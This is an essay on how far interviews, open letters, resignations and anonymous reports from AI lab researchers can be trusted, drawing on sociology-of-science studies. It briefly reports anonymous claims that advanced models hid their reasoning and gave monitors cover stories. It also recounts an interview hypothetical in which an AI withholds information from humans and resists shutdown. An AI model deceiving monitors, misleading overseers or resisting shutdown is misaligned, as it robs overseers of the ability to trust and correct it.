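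Field accepts that the companies have strong incentives to exaggerate, but still argues that nobody can safely dismiss self-improving AI as hype. One reason to agree is that somebody advertising a product has good reason to call it powerful but very little reason to add that its makers can't control it. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match what its developers intend) and was not clearly on track to get one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

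A reputation for danger can also reduce a company's sales. In 2026 the US government restricted several new AI models because of what they could do. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Companies that plan to sell shares also have a legal motive to describe risks, separate from candour or promotion, because they must disclose material risks in the prospectus and investors can sue over an omission.

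Sun's test for hype is to ask people in companies, universities, policy, both political parties and independent organisations. If many of them agree, she thinks the claim is probably not hype. This is a sensible test of whether a danger is real, provided the outsiders have their own evidence and are not relying on what the labs told them. It doesn't show whether a particular lab researcher means what they say.

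### Acts that cost the speaker something

Sincerity is easier to judge when people have something to lose by speaking out. Suppose that in a given year 2% of the lab researchers who think their work is reckless resign and announce why, and that 0.1% of the others do the same, perhaps for attention. (Both figures are invented.) A public resignation then multiplies by 20 the odds that the researcher really thinks the work is reckless. Staying hardly changes those odds, because 98% of the researchers who think their work is reckless also stay. A low number of resignations is therefore weak evidence that staff are unworried.

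Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and urged other researchers to consider their position. He left weeks before Anthropic expected to list its shares. How much he gave up depends on how many shares he had already earned and how easily he could find other work, but someone who only wanted to promote the company would not have resigned this way. Hubinger and Marks publicly backed some of his claims while keeping their jobs. They risked less, particularly at a company that has long presented itself as the one most concerned with safety.

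People also leave for more than one reason. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered the departure of another Anthropic researcher, who said he was leaving partly to write poetry.

Far more people signed the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, but each risked much less. The signatories wrote that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, according to a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total was 1,224 a day later, and Willison put it at 1,324 in early August.

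| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These figures come from *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi that strongly supports the statement. One observer worked them out from the website and from staff numbers on LinkedIn. They cover employees of every kind, and the signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as chief scientists.

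Signing was fairly safe for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. An employee's public agreement with the boss is weak evidence of what the employee privately believes. The high share of signatories at Anthropic may mean that more people there are worried, or just that signing was easier.

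The request to the US government was also mild. Signatories asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, and thezvi thinks the drafters chose the wording to attract as many important names as possible. One policy specialist who had talked to many signatories told Nolan they did not want a pause. The 70 public comments beneath the signatures show how widely views differed among people who accepted this wording. An OpenAI employee who works on pretraining was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A Google scientist warned that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but thought governments should plan it properly if they were going to try.

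The comments that go beyond the official line are better evidence of sincerity than the signatures. One Google employee, writing under his own name, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Someone who only wanted to promote the company would have little reason to write that. Along with the resignations, such remarks make it very likely that a good number of lab researchers really are afraid. The companies' motives are harder to judge, because an executive can believe a warning and also notice that it helps sell the product.

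### What anonymity adds

Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267 people) withheld their names, even though the statement was mild and had powerful supporters. Some may have wanted privacy, but others presumably expected trouble from colleagues, managers or the public.

Anonymity makes it less risky for researchers to be candid, but also to exaggerate, because an unnamed speaker whose prediction fails loses no reputation. Nor does it remove private motives. A researcher who is losing an argument inside a company may talk to a reporter to win it.

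*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

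Much of this matched what people were already saying under their own names. Mills quotes a public post in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The anonymous sources added criticism of executives they still worked for, and details of unreleased models that a named employee could not have revealed. They said, for instance, that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a cover story.

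Readers have to take the sources' positions on trust. Some worked outside the two companies, and those inside may have attended the same meetings and repeated the same rumours, so two dozen sources may not be two dozen independent observations. The sources also cannot show what proportion of roughly 16,000 employees "many" refers to. The companies' replies help a little, since neither, as Mills quotes them, contradicted the claim that the models were hard to control. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

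Field proposes two ways for the US government to get better answers. Public hearings under oath would make lying riskier, though a witness who has prepared with lawyers can still choose what to emphasise. A permanent programme of anonymised interviews with lab researchers would make it less risky to be candid. Officials could compare the two sets of answers, and a large gap would suggest that people were adjusting what they said in public.

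### How often scientists admit misconduct

Surveys about research misconduct give some idea of how much scientists conceal. Daniele Fanelli combined such surveys in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009). About 2% of scientists admitted they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, while about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had. Respondents admitted less when the questions used the words "fabrication" or "falsification". After adjusting for differences between the surveys, Fanelli found that medical and pharmacological researchers reported more misconduct than others.

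Several colleagues may know about the same offender, so the gap Fanelli found doesn't mean that six offenders in seven lie about their misconduct. Suppose that 2% of scientists have falsified data, that all of these offenders admit it, and that each scientist would know about any falsification by eight colleagues. If offenders are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the eight is an offender is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Respondents could therefore all be honest and still produce almost the same gap. Some probably do hide misconduct, but the two percentages cannot show how many.

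An experiment by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec gives better evidence. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), they anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 American psychologists about their use of such practices. They told a randomly chosen group that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. To score honesty without knowing the truth, they also asked respondents to estimate how many colleagues would admit to each practice. The scoring formula rewarded answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy.

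Of the psychologists given no incentive to answer truthfully, 0.6% admitted falsifying data, compared with 1.7% of those given one. The incentive also raised the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, from 27% to 35%. It made little difference for practices psychologists considered easy to defend, such as leaving some measured outcomes out of a paper, which more than 60% admitted with or without the incentive. Respondents apparently held back most about the most shameful practices, even though nobody could identify them. However, few people in either group admitted falsification, so those rates are uncertain, and only about a third of those invited took part.

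These were written surveys about past conduct, mostly with yes-or-no answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an hour-long interview about the future of AI. Interviewers could measure the effect in interviews directly by randomly assigning lab researchers to speak on the record or anonymously and asking both groups the same few questions. Researchers who refused to speak on the record would have to stay in the comparison, perhaps by answering anonymously after they declined, because they may have the most to hide.

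## Can scientists' accounts of their own discoveries be taken as fact?

Even honest scientists can give very different accounts of the same research, depending on who is listening and what they are trying to explain. Much of the evidence comes from science and technology studies, which examines how people produce scientific knowledge and technology. For *Opening Pandora's Box*, a classic of that discipline, Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed biochemists in the late 1970s, around the time that the main dispute in the biochemists' field led to a Nobel Prize. They concluded that sociologists could not use such interviews to establish what scientists had really done or believed. If they are right, interviews with AI researchers can't establish what those researchers really did or believed either.

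### The dispute over ATP

By the 1950s, biochemists knew that animal cells make ATP in mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell. They also knew that the energy comes from the respiratory chain, a series of reactions in the mitochondrion's inner membrane. They didn't know how the energy got from the chain to the ATP. Most assumed that the chain produced a high-energy compound that passed the energy on, because a simpler reaction they already understood worked that way. Laboratories spent years looking for the compound, and several wrongly announced that they had found it.

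In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed that no such compound was needed. In his chemiosmotic theory, the chain moves protons to one side of the membrane, and they release energy for making ATP as they flow back. The big American laboratories ignored or opposed the theory for most of the 1960s. Mitchell won the Nobel Prize in 1978, although biochemists were still arguing about details, such as how many protons cross the membrane at each stage of the chain. Mitchell thought two, but others had results that pointed to three or four.

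The interviewees were about half of the British and American scientists who published regularly on the subject, according to *A possible history of the field*, one of the book's chapters. The interviews averaged between two and a half and three hours. Gilbert and Mulkay also collected some 400 research articles, extracts from textbooks, and letters that the leading figures had circulated privately. They gave everyone a pseudonym, and Mitchell's was "Spencer".

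### The same research in print and in conversation

*Contexts of scientific discourse*, another chapter, compares two research papers with what their main authors said in interviews. In one paper, a biochemist the book calls Leman wrote that recent results from several laboratories suggested a new model of how ATP forms, and he presented his own work as bearing on a critical test of it. In the interview, he said that the head of the laboratory where he then worked had run into a seminar, pulled him out and taken about 30 seconds to explain an idea that had come to him while looking over old data. Leman remembered thinking, "Oh my God, this must be right!" They then designed experiments.

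If Leman's spoken account is correct, a reader of the paper would get the order of events wrong. He wrote that the results had suggested the model, but by his spoken account the model had inspired the experiments that produced them. His references also show that the "several laboratories" were no more than two, and that he had worked in one of them.

Gilbert and Mulkay call the style of research papers the empiricist repertoire. Scientists who use it write as if the data led to the conclusion by themselves and any competent person would have reached it. In the contingent repertoire, scientists explain what people did and believed by personality, skill, friendship, ambition or chance, which implies that things could have turned out differently with other people. The biochemists used both repertoires in interviews, but almost only the empiricist one in their papers.

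The other author, Spender, described his methods in print as a set of standard procedures. He told the interviewers that he was supposed to write so that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but that this was impossible. Results depended on the local water, on skills he took for granted, and on what he called "finger factor". His team had used the chemical mannitol mainly because somebody in Japan had used it ten years earlier. His introduction also didn't mention that some colleagues doubted whether the effect he was measuring existed.

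Spender wasn't necessarily misleading anyone. As he said, a paper meant to present the science has little room for the emotional side, and specialists can infer what it leaves out. Because outsiders can't, an interview may well be better than the published paper for learning how a discovery came about.

### How scientists explain other people's mistakes

In interviews, the biochemists usually explained their own views by citing experimental evidence (the empiricist repertoire) and their opponents' views by citing personal factors such as prejudice (the contingent repertoire). Crosskey, a young British supporter of Mitchell, said that he accepted the chemiosmotic theory because his experiments kept producing the results he had predicted from it. Gowan, an eminent researcher in the United States, rejected the theory. Crosskey attributed this to prejudice, saying that Gowan was defensive about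 his own models and wouldn't make the effort to understand a new one.

Gowan gave almost the opposite explanation. He said that he was only stating the facts as he saw them. According to him, Mitchell had published his ideas in unrefereed "little grey books", which had created "an aura of fact", and Crosskey and his colleagues had then promoted the theory without asking whether it was right.

*Accounting for error*, the chapter that contains these passages, counts 65 places in the 34 interviews where a scientist explained why somebody was wrong. In 60 of them, the speaker attributed his own view to evidence and the other person's to something else, such as stubbornness, a strong personality, fear for a career or, in one case, being in America. Gilbert and Mulkay call this pattern asymmetrical accounting for error. The biochemist Beamish came closest to an exception. He said that each camp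 thought the other was too emotionally involved for rational argument. Yet he could not see how Mitchell could fail to accept that the experiments by Beamish's side were right.

Gilbert and Mulkay considered the possibility that Gowan really was prejudiced, but argued that if all such accounts were true, every major contributor to the field would have been incompetent. The accounts also changed to suit the argument. Crosskey called the theory complicated when he was explaining why Gowan had not grasped it, but elsewhere said it was basically simple. Gowan had also understood the theory well enough to produce results that its supporters needed considerable further work to answer.

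The best evidence that these explanations depend on the speaker's scientific opinion comes from Roberts, who had not quite made up his mind about the number of protons. He said that if Mitchell was right, his opponents had rushed into experiments and overlooked technical details, but if not, Mitchell's intuition had misled him. Roberts had not observed either error, and would choose between the two explanations once he knew who was correct.

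Scientists do sometimes cling to theories for bad reasons, so a scientist who explains his opponents' views this way may be right. But he would probably have given such an explanation whether or not it was true, so it tells us little beyond which side he is on. The same caution applies to the AI interviews. One person whom Field and colleagues interviewed attributed the labs' confidence to evidence, for example, while a lab employee attributed academics' silence to worries about funding. Interviewers could ask people what evidence best supports those they disagree with, and what apart from evidence might have led their own colleagues to their opinion.

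Sociologists, too, can credit their own conclusions to careful study and explain colleagues' reactions by personal motives. In *On SSK and Conversing with Scientists* (Rodrigues and Mulkay, 2018), Michael Mulkay recalled that the more carefully and rigorously he looked at interviews with biochemists, the less he could build a single version of events from them. He guessed that colleagues had neglected one of his later books out of defensiveness. He then admitted that the book probably was a bit frivolous, and called his conclusion about the biochemists an "insight or feeling or mistake".

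### How the facts always win in the end

Scientists appear to contradict themselves when they say that evidence settles scientific questions and also that big egos run the field. *The truth will out* describes how the biochemists reconciled these claims by saying that personalities matter for a while but the facts become clear in the end. Barton, for example, said a colleague bitterly opposed everything a certain rival published, but that science still progressed objectively because enough people would repeat and extend the experiments. When the interviewer began a sentence about experimental evidence, Barton finished it by saying that at the end of the day it "solves everything", and everyone laughed.

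Both losers and winners can use this argument, because nobody has to say when the facts will come out. Hawkins, who disliked all the existing theories, said that 90% of the field had once believed in the chemical compound and 90% now believed in Mitchell's theory, and that neither majority proved anything. He was still sure that the facts would come out eventually. Gilbert and Mulkay found only ten examples of this argument, so they have much less evidence for it than for the asymmetry. One of the ten was a partial exception, because Cookson decided, after a rival had overturned a result he trusted, that truth is "simply what most people are willing to believe today".

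People who turned out to be right can easily tell the history of their field as a victory of evidence over personality, because they attribute the false beliefs to personality and the true ones to evidence. Many of the biochemists told their history as a story of David and Goliath, in which Mitchell took on three rich American laboratories almost alone. But Hinton, who had worked on a different theory, did not portray Mitchell as a hero. He described the chemiosmotic theory as one of several simple early models and thought real understanding would have to wait for better experiments.

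### Did the biochemists agree?

In a lecture in the 1970s, Mitchell showed a graph in which support for his theory rose smoothly among 18 scientists between 1961 and 1973. Several interviewees told Gilbert and Mulkay that the graph was accurate, but others objected. *Constructing and deconstructing consensus* sorts their objections into three kinds.

Some objections to Mitchell's graph concerned whom he counted as part of the field. Jennings complained that Mitchell had left him out and had included people who did not belong. Mitchell had based the graph on a review article that cited 115 different first authors, and he did not explain how he chose his 18 names. He had also combined researchers who studied ATP in animals with those who studied it in plants, who accepted his theory much faster. Two separate curves would probably have shown that the plant specialists converted quickly while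 most of the others continued to resist.

Other objections concerned what each person believed. The graph showed Warlock as half convinced, but he said he was fully convinced that Mitchell was half right.

The hardest problem was establishing what Mitchell's chemiosmotic theory was. Grant counted himself a supporter, but reduced the theory to the idea that cells use a proton gradient across a membrane to make ATP. He also thought Mitchell had ignored what happens at the membrane's surface, which Mitchell denied. Milner doubted two of the theory's central claims but still called his own view chemiosmotic, although he thought the name no longer suited it.

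Scientists could therefore describe the same people, in the same period, as agreeing or disagreeing. Mitchell said all the big people in the field had come round. Harding went down the names on the graph and said the top half "haven't really been converted". Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that a field has no single degree of consensus at a given moment, only "varying degrees of consensus" that depend on who is speaking and in what situation. They thought nobody could measure consensus definitively, even in principle.

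That goes too far, because their own interviews suggest a fairly clear pattern. Most of the biochemists accepted that a difference in protons exists across the membrane and can drive ATP production. They disagreed about how many protons cross, by what route, and exactly how the ATP forms. Researchers could have asked everyone on a published list of names about each of these claims and counted the answers. The study does rule out asking scientists how much agreement there is in their field and treating the average answer as a measurement, as the sociologist Karin Knorr had done.

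The same three objections apply when an author writes that AI researchers agree. "AI will automate AI research" might mean that coding assistants will do most of the programming, or that a company could dismiss its scientists. People who expect quite different futures can all accept the sentence, just as Grant and Mitchell both accepted the chemiosmotic theory. A reader needs to know which researchers the author counted, exactly what statement each accepted, and whether they said so themselves or somebody else said it for them. An employee who says everyone at the lab expects AI to automate AI research is in much the same position as Mitchell with his graph.

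### The same story fifteen years later

The geneticists in a more recent study told some of their stories in almost the same way when they were interviewed again 15 years later. Atkinson and Sampson (2019), in *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, compared two sets of interviews with five members of a Cardiff team that had helped to find the gene for myotonic dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. One researcher interviewed them in 1992, shortly after the discovery, and Sampson interviewed them again in 2007. She did not read the earlier interviews until she had analysed her own.

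In both interviews the team's leader described a "stroke of luck" from the early 1980s. An American oil millionaire who had myotonic dystrophy wanted to pay for research into it, and the team applied. They did not know which chromosome the gene was on, so they put down a weak guess. Then the leader heard at a conference in Israel that another gene was on chromosome 19. The team already knew that this gene was linked to the one they were looking for, so theirs had to be on chromosome 19 too. The leader rushed home and changed the number just in time, and the millionaire's fund paid for the project as a speculative one.

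The leader's 1992 and 2007 accounts differ in a few details. In 1992 the leader said the wrong guess had been chromosome 4, but by 2007 had forgotten the number. In the 1992 account, the team crossed out the number and "rescued" the application "from the post". In the 2007 account, the application was still in the office because staff had been busy or off sick, and the team covered the old number with correction fluid. Only the 2007 account mentions that the millionaire's children were ill as well.

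A postdoctoral researcher on the team told both interviewers how her hands had shaken when she saw the result that revealed the genetic fault. Atkinson and Sampson call this narrative stability. They think people who tell a story often enough end up with a fixed version that they can use in any interview. The geneticist Barbara McClintock seems to have had a stock of such stories about her career. The Cardiff leader told Sampson she probably already knew about the stroke of luck, which suggests that the story was well known by then.

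Atkinson and Sampson say that their comparison does not test whether the stories are true. It also doesn't show how common stable stories are, because Atkinson and Sampson picked two especially clear examples and did not count how many of the five scientists' other stories had changed.

### Can talk be both changeable and fixed?

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they compared different things. Gilbert and Mulkay compared accounts that served different purposes, such as a research paper and an interview, or two stages of an argument. In Cardiff the purpose hardly changed, since both times a social scientist came to the geneticists' workplace and asked open questions about the same discovery. The Cardiff result shows that a story can last fifteen years, but not that the leader would have told it the same way to a rival or in a report to the funder.

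The accounts also differed in subject matter. The stories that stayed the same were anecdotes about a particular application and a particular morning in the laboratory, while the biochemists' accounts shifted mostly in their judgements of whether a theory was simple, whether Gowan understood it, and whether the field agreed. A single interview can easily contain both stable anecdotes and shifting judgements, because people can learn the plot of an anecdote but make judgements afresh to support the point they are making at the time.

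The consistency of a scientist's account is a poor test of its truth. Suppose people repeat 90% of their true favourite stories in nearly the same form, and 80% of the ones they have embellished. Hearing nearly the same version twice then raises the odds that it is true by only an eighth. A changed account does not show that somebody lied either, since Spender could truthfully describe his methods both as a standard procedure and as a matter of "finger factor".

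The postdoctoral researcher's story also shows that the vivid part of a memory may not be what a historian needs. Research groups in Cardiff and London were collaborating but also competing, and the exact timing of their results was later disputed. In 1992 she said she had known that the London group already had the result, and was glad, because otherwise she might not have believed her own. In 2007 she said that her result came on the morning a colleague left for London, and that the London group "had found something as well". She describes her hands shaking in both accounts, but only the first makes it clear that London was ahead.

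### The historians' reply

Gilbert and Mulkay put their argument to historians in an article, and Shapin replied on the historians' behalf in *Talking History* (1984). He found two proposals in their work. The first was that historians should also study how scientists' talk changes with the setting. Shapin welcomed this and agreed that no kind of talk gives direct access to the past. The second, which he found in several of their earlier papers, was that scholars should study only the talk and stop trying to explain what scientists did and believed.

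He thought this second proposal caricatured historians as simply believing whatever scientists say most often. Historians compare what a scientist said in public and in private with what the scientist did, and may well decide that the most frequent statement is the least reliable. They also don't claim to have the one best version. Someone who points at an animal can call it a pig or a "pink hairy beast", and neither description makes the other false.

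Shapin also pointed out that Gilbert and Mulkay were interpreting their material just as historians do. Quotations don't come labelled as empiricist or contingent. He invited readers to try reading a passage that Gilbert and Mulkay had called empiricist as full of personal circumstances, and he thought this was perfectly possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks studying talk is safer than studying events, but it doesn't prove that historians can find out what happened, since both kinds of scholar might be wrong.

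A better reason for confidence is that historians have other sources. Gilbert and Mulkay objected that laboratory notebooks, diaries and papers are also partial and written for a purpose. That is true, but the purposes are different. A biochemist interviewed in 1979 knew that Mitchell had won the Nobel Prize and might have adjusted the story to fit, which someone writing in a notebook in 1965 could not have done. If the interview and the notebook agree, the most likely explanation is usually that the event happened.

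Gilbert and Mulkay themselves used an interview as evidence of an event. They wanted to show that scientists explain errors asymmetrically outside interviews too, and one of their examples was a letter in which a biochemist called Sephton complained about biased referees. To show that Sephton also said such things to his colleagues, they relied on another interviewee, who had mentioned it without being asked. It was reasonable to believe this account because the letter supported it.

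Robinson (1986), a pharmacologist, also objected. In *Appreciating Key Experiments*, he disputed their conclusion, drawn from the biochemists' differing answers, that the idea of a key experiment was meaningless. He thought they had not understood the science. His article discusses the acid-bath experiment of 1966, in which chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, made ATP in the dark after researchers moved them from an acid to an alkaline solution. The move created a difference in proton concentration across the membrane, which was enough to produce ATP, as Mitchell's theory predicted. Robinson argued that scientists' responses to a key experiment at the time show how important it was. He recommended examining other sources and also questioning scientists about the crucial issues, which requires an interviewer who knows what those issues are.

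Shapin and Robinson have the stronger argument, and interviews can still be used as evidence of events, although some parts of an interview are much better evidence than others. A description of a specific thing the speaker saw or did is fairly good evidence, and much better if a document from the time supports it. An explanation of why a rival was wrong is very weak evidence on its own, and so is a report that the whole field agreed. Accounts of the speaker's own success are somewhere in between. Leman's story of the interrupted seminar is more believable because it makes his published paper look less impartial. The Cardiff leader's admission of luck is less convincing, since successful people often include a lucky break in a story otherwise about hard work.

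The claims in the Cardiff story also differ in strength. A surviving application with a 19 typed over another number would confirm that somebody made the change. Whether the change won the money depends on what the funders thought, and the leader could only repeat what other people had said about that.

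## How does the interviewer change the answers?

Unlike the social scientists who interviewed the Cardiff geneticists, many people who interview AI researchers work on AI themselves, have opinions about its risks, and explain some of those opinions during the interview. This can produce an interviewer effect, a change in answers caused by who the interviewer is or what they say.

An interviewer can change the answers in four ways. Interviewees may answer differently because of the interviewer's profession, reputation or known views. They may adopt the interviewer's definitions and arguments. The interviewer chooses which answers to probe and which questions to skip. Interviewees also guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and may say it, or say the opposite if they dislike the project.

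### Interviews that changed people's minds

These effects are unusually clear in Gates's 97 interviews with machine-learning researchers, because Gates presented arguments to the interviewees and later asked what difference the conversation had made. In the interviews, held in February and early March 2022, Gates gave a short talk about AI's progress since 2012, the abilities of the language model GPT-3, and the money and talent going into the field before asking when AI might be able to do all human jobs.

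Gates then asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and explained that engineers struggle to turn human values into something a machine can optimise. Gates asked the interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. A second argument was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. In Gates's example, the AI executive leaves information out of a memo so that humans will approve its plans.

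Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the subject of the first argument. Thirty of those who had not heard of it called the argument valid. Their answers show how machine-learning researchers react to Gates's version of the argument, but not what they believed before the interview.

Some people changed position as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AI of this kind would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Two said within 50 years, three said 50 to 200 years and four said longer. Gates checked four of those nine transcripts, and in all four the person gave the estimate after saying it would never arrive. Of the 58 people who answered whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers.

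These changes in answers mattered more because Gates counted anyone who ever called the first argument valid as accepting it. Further discussion could therefore raise the total but not lower it. By this count, 55 of 95 people (58%) accepted the argument. But 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If a single rejection had counted as disagreement, at most 39% would have accepted the argument.

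In late July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got replies from 82. Of those, 42 (51%) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had caused them to do something new in their work. Whatever the other 15 interviewees would have said, the share of all 97 reporting a lasting effect on their beliefs would be between 43% and 59%, so missing answers cannot have distorted the first figure much.

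The 51% is harder to interpret because the question did not ask which beliefs had changed or in what direction. Of the people who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the unconvinced may have moved towards Gates's view later, but others may have found the problem interesting or thought of better objections. The 13 people who had shown some interest in alignment research seemed the most receptive, but none reported doing anything new at work. Gates also asked these questions personally, in an email requesting permission to publish the transcript, so some people may have said yes out of politeness.

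The study had no control group. AI developed quickly in the spring of 2022, and some interviewees would have changed their beliefs even without talking to Gates. To measure the effect of the arguments, Gates could have asked everyone the same questions at the start and the end, and presented the arguments to a randomly chosen half. Without that comparison, the follow-up shows only that many people thought the conversation had influenced them.

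Gates's interviews were partly meant to persuade. Gates's summary of the results includes advice for people who recruit researchers to AI safety, such as which objections to expect and what examples to prepare. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which introduced the first 11 transcripts, recommends them to anyone planning outreach to AI researchers and compares interviewing with therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors". An interviewer has to present arguments to learn which ones persuade researchers, but this makes the interviews a poor measure of what researchers think when nobody is trying to persuade them.

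### Questions that sceptics did not get

Gates did not ask every interviewee whether they would work on alignment research. Gates tended to skip the question with people who thought general AI would never arrive or who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, but asked it more often as the study went on. Only 55 of the 97 interviewees answered it.

This can create a difference between groups where the answers show none. The table splits the interviewees by whether they ever called the first argument valid. It leaves out two people with no recorded opinion on the argument, and a few whose answers about alignment research did not fit the categories. The counts come from Gates's rounded percentages.

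| | Called the argument valid | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 55 | 40 |
| Gave a usable answer about alignment research | 37 | 13 |
| Were interested or already doing it | 12 | 4 |
| Interested, as a share of all interviewees | 22% | 10% |
| Interested, as a share of those who answered | 32% | 31% |

Among all interviewees, those who accepted the argument seem twice as interested in alignment research as those who didn't. Among people who answered the question, the two groups are almost equally interested. Neither comparison is fair, because the first treats everyone without an answer as uninterested, and the 13 sceptics in the second were probably more receptive than the other sceptics, because Gates chose whom to ask.

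The finding that 24 of 58 people had changed their minds has the same weakness. Gates made this a regular question only in later interviews, and tended to skip it with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. The 24 are 41% of those with an answer, but 25% of all 97. The true figure could be even higher than 41%, since some people missed the question simply because they were interviewed early.

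Skipping a question that will annoy a busy person is sensible in conversation. But this study reports percentages, so Gates could instead have asked everybody a one-sentence version, or tossed a coin to decide which sceptics got the full question. Gates did record, for each question, who was likely to miss it and why, and nobody could make these corrections without that record.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 participants using 14 main questions, one of them optional, and added follow-ups as needed. They report that five participants clearly preferred transparency rules to fixed limits on AI, often without being asked directly. Volunteering an opinion is good evidence that someone holds it. But the other 20 might have agreed if asked, so we can't use five as an estimate of how many participants held that preference.

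### Definitions supplied with the question

Field and colleagues told participants what the main terms meant, though they did not set out to persuade anyone. They described an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which would then do the same, faster and better, until the process no longer needed people. They described a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from AI developers or governments.

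Such definitions help to prevent the confusion that surrounded Mitchell's theory, which people could accept while meaning different things by it. They can also affect how many people agree. The team's main subject was AI systems that automate AI research. The definition they started from required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They loosened it to cover any system "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so that participants could describe whatever future they had in mind. A good coding assistant arguably met the looser definition in 2025, when no AI system met the stricter one, so two participants who both called automated research a severe risk may have been thinking of very different systems.

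The definition of a red line assumes that crossing some limit deserves a big response. A participant who thinks no fixed limit should trigger one has to reject the premise before answering. Several participants did so, and opinion on red lines was divided, so the definition probably did not change the answers much.

The order of the questions may have had more influence. Early on, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a single year by automating AI research, and summarized it for those who didn't know it. In the next question, the interviewer suggested that AI might feed back on itself, "for instance if AI systems can produce research that makes them better researchers". Participants heard both before the eleventh question, which asked how worried they were about automated research compared with other AI risks.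 People may well rank a danger higher after discussing it for most of an interview than if they were first asked what worried them most about AI. That could have inflated the number of participants, 20 of the 25, who put automated research among the most severe and urgent risks. Experiments that randomly vary the wording of a survey can measure effects like this, but this study didn't vary it.

Ideas are safer evidence when participants raise them before the interviewer does. For example, two participants, unprompted, named companies keeping their best models for internal use as a sign of rapid progress. Authors could easily mark which statements were unprompted.

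Experts sometimes resist an interviewer's definition. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this definition dumb, proposed another, and answered the question they preferred. They were safety specialists who had thought about the subject for years. Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of alignment and had no alternative definition ready, so they were probably easier to influence.

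Another question in *Big Picture AI Safety* asked participants to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that AI would otherwise have caused, and to say what the community had done. This is a good way to collect plans, but it leaves no room for the view that the catastrophe was never likely or that the community could not have stopped it. The questions also changed gradually in response to participants' feedback over nearly a year of interviews, so early and late participants may have disagreed partly because they were asked different questions. The author acknowledges "a whole bunch of framing effects that I did not control for".

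### Who is asking

Gates thought an interviewer probably had to be fairly "in-group" for researchers to have these conversations at all. In the introduction to the transcripts, Gates listed some likely advantages: a friendly manner, familiarity with AI and the safety arguments, a postdoc at Stanford, and some AI work at Berkeley. Gates also suspected that interviewees' openness depends on their relationship with the interviewer, however good the arguments are.

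The same familiarity can let interviewees guess what the interviewer thinks. The interviewer for Field and colleagues began every interview by giving his name and saying that Professor David Krueger was supervising the research. Krueger's opinions on the subject were well known. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, he had said it was highly plausible that the world could go from disruptive but manageable AI to superhuman systems running amok in less than a month. A participant who knew this, or who knew that a training programme for AI safety research was paying for the study, could guess that the team took the danger seriously. Some participants might then have stressed their worries, and others, tired of the safety community, their doubts. We don't know whether either happened.

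The obvious way to test whether the interviewer changes the answers is to randomly assign participants to one of two interviewers, one known to be worried and the other known to be sceptical. A study of 25 people is too small for this to reveal much, because if about 80% of all participants ranked the risk high, the two halves could differ by around 30 percentage points by chance. It could still show whether people raised different arguments with each interviewer.

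### When the interviewees persuade the interviewer

Interviewees can also influence the interviewer. In August 2026, Field wrote that, because of the interviews, he found the case for concern "harder to dismiss". Gates learned a lot from the interviews about gaps in Gates's own thinking. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports more opposition than expected to standard views in AI safety, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

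Interviewers ought to change their minds when they hear good arguments, but one who becomes convinced halfway through a study may press the remaining sceptics harder, and will read the transcripts with the new opinion in mind. Readers can also count the same evidence twice. If 20 of 25 researchers are worried and their interviewer ends up worried too, the interviewer's conclusion adds little unless it rests on something the published findings leave out.

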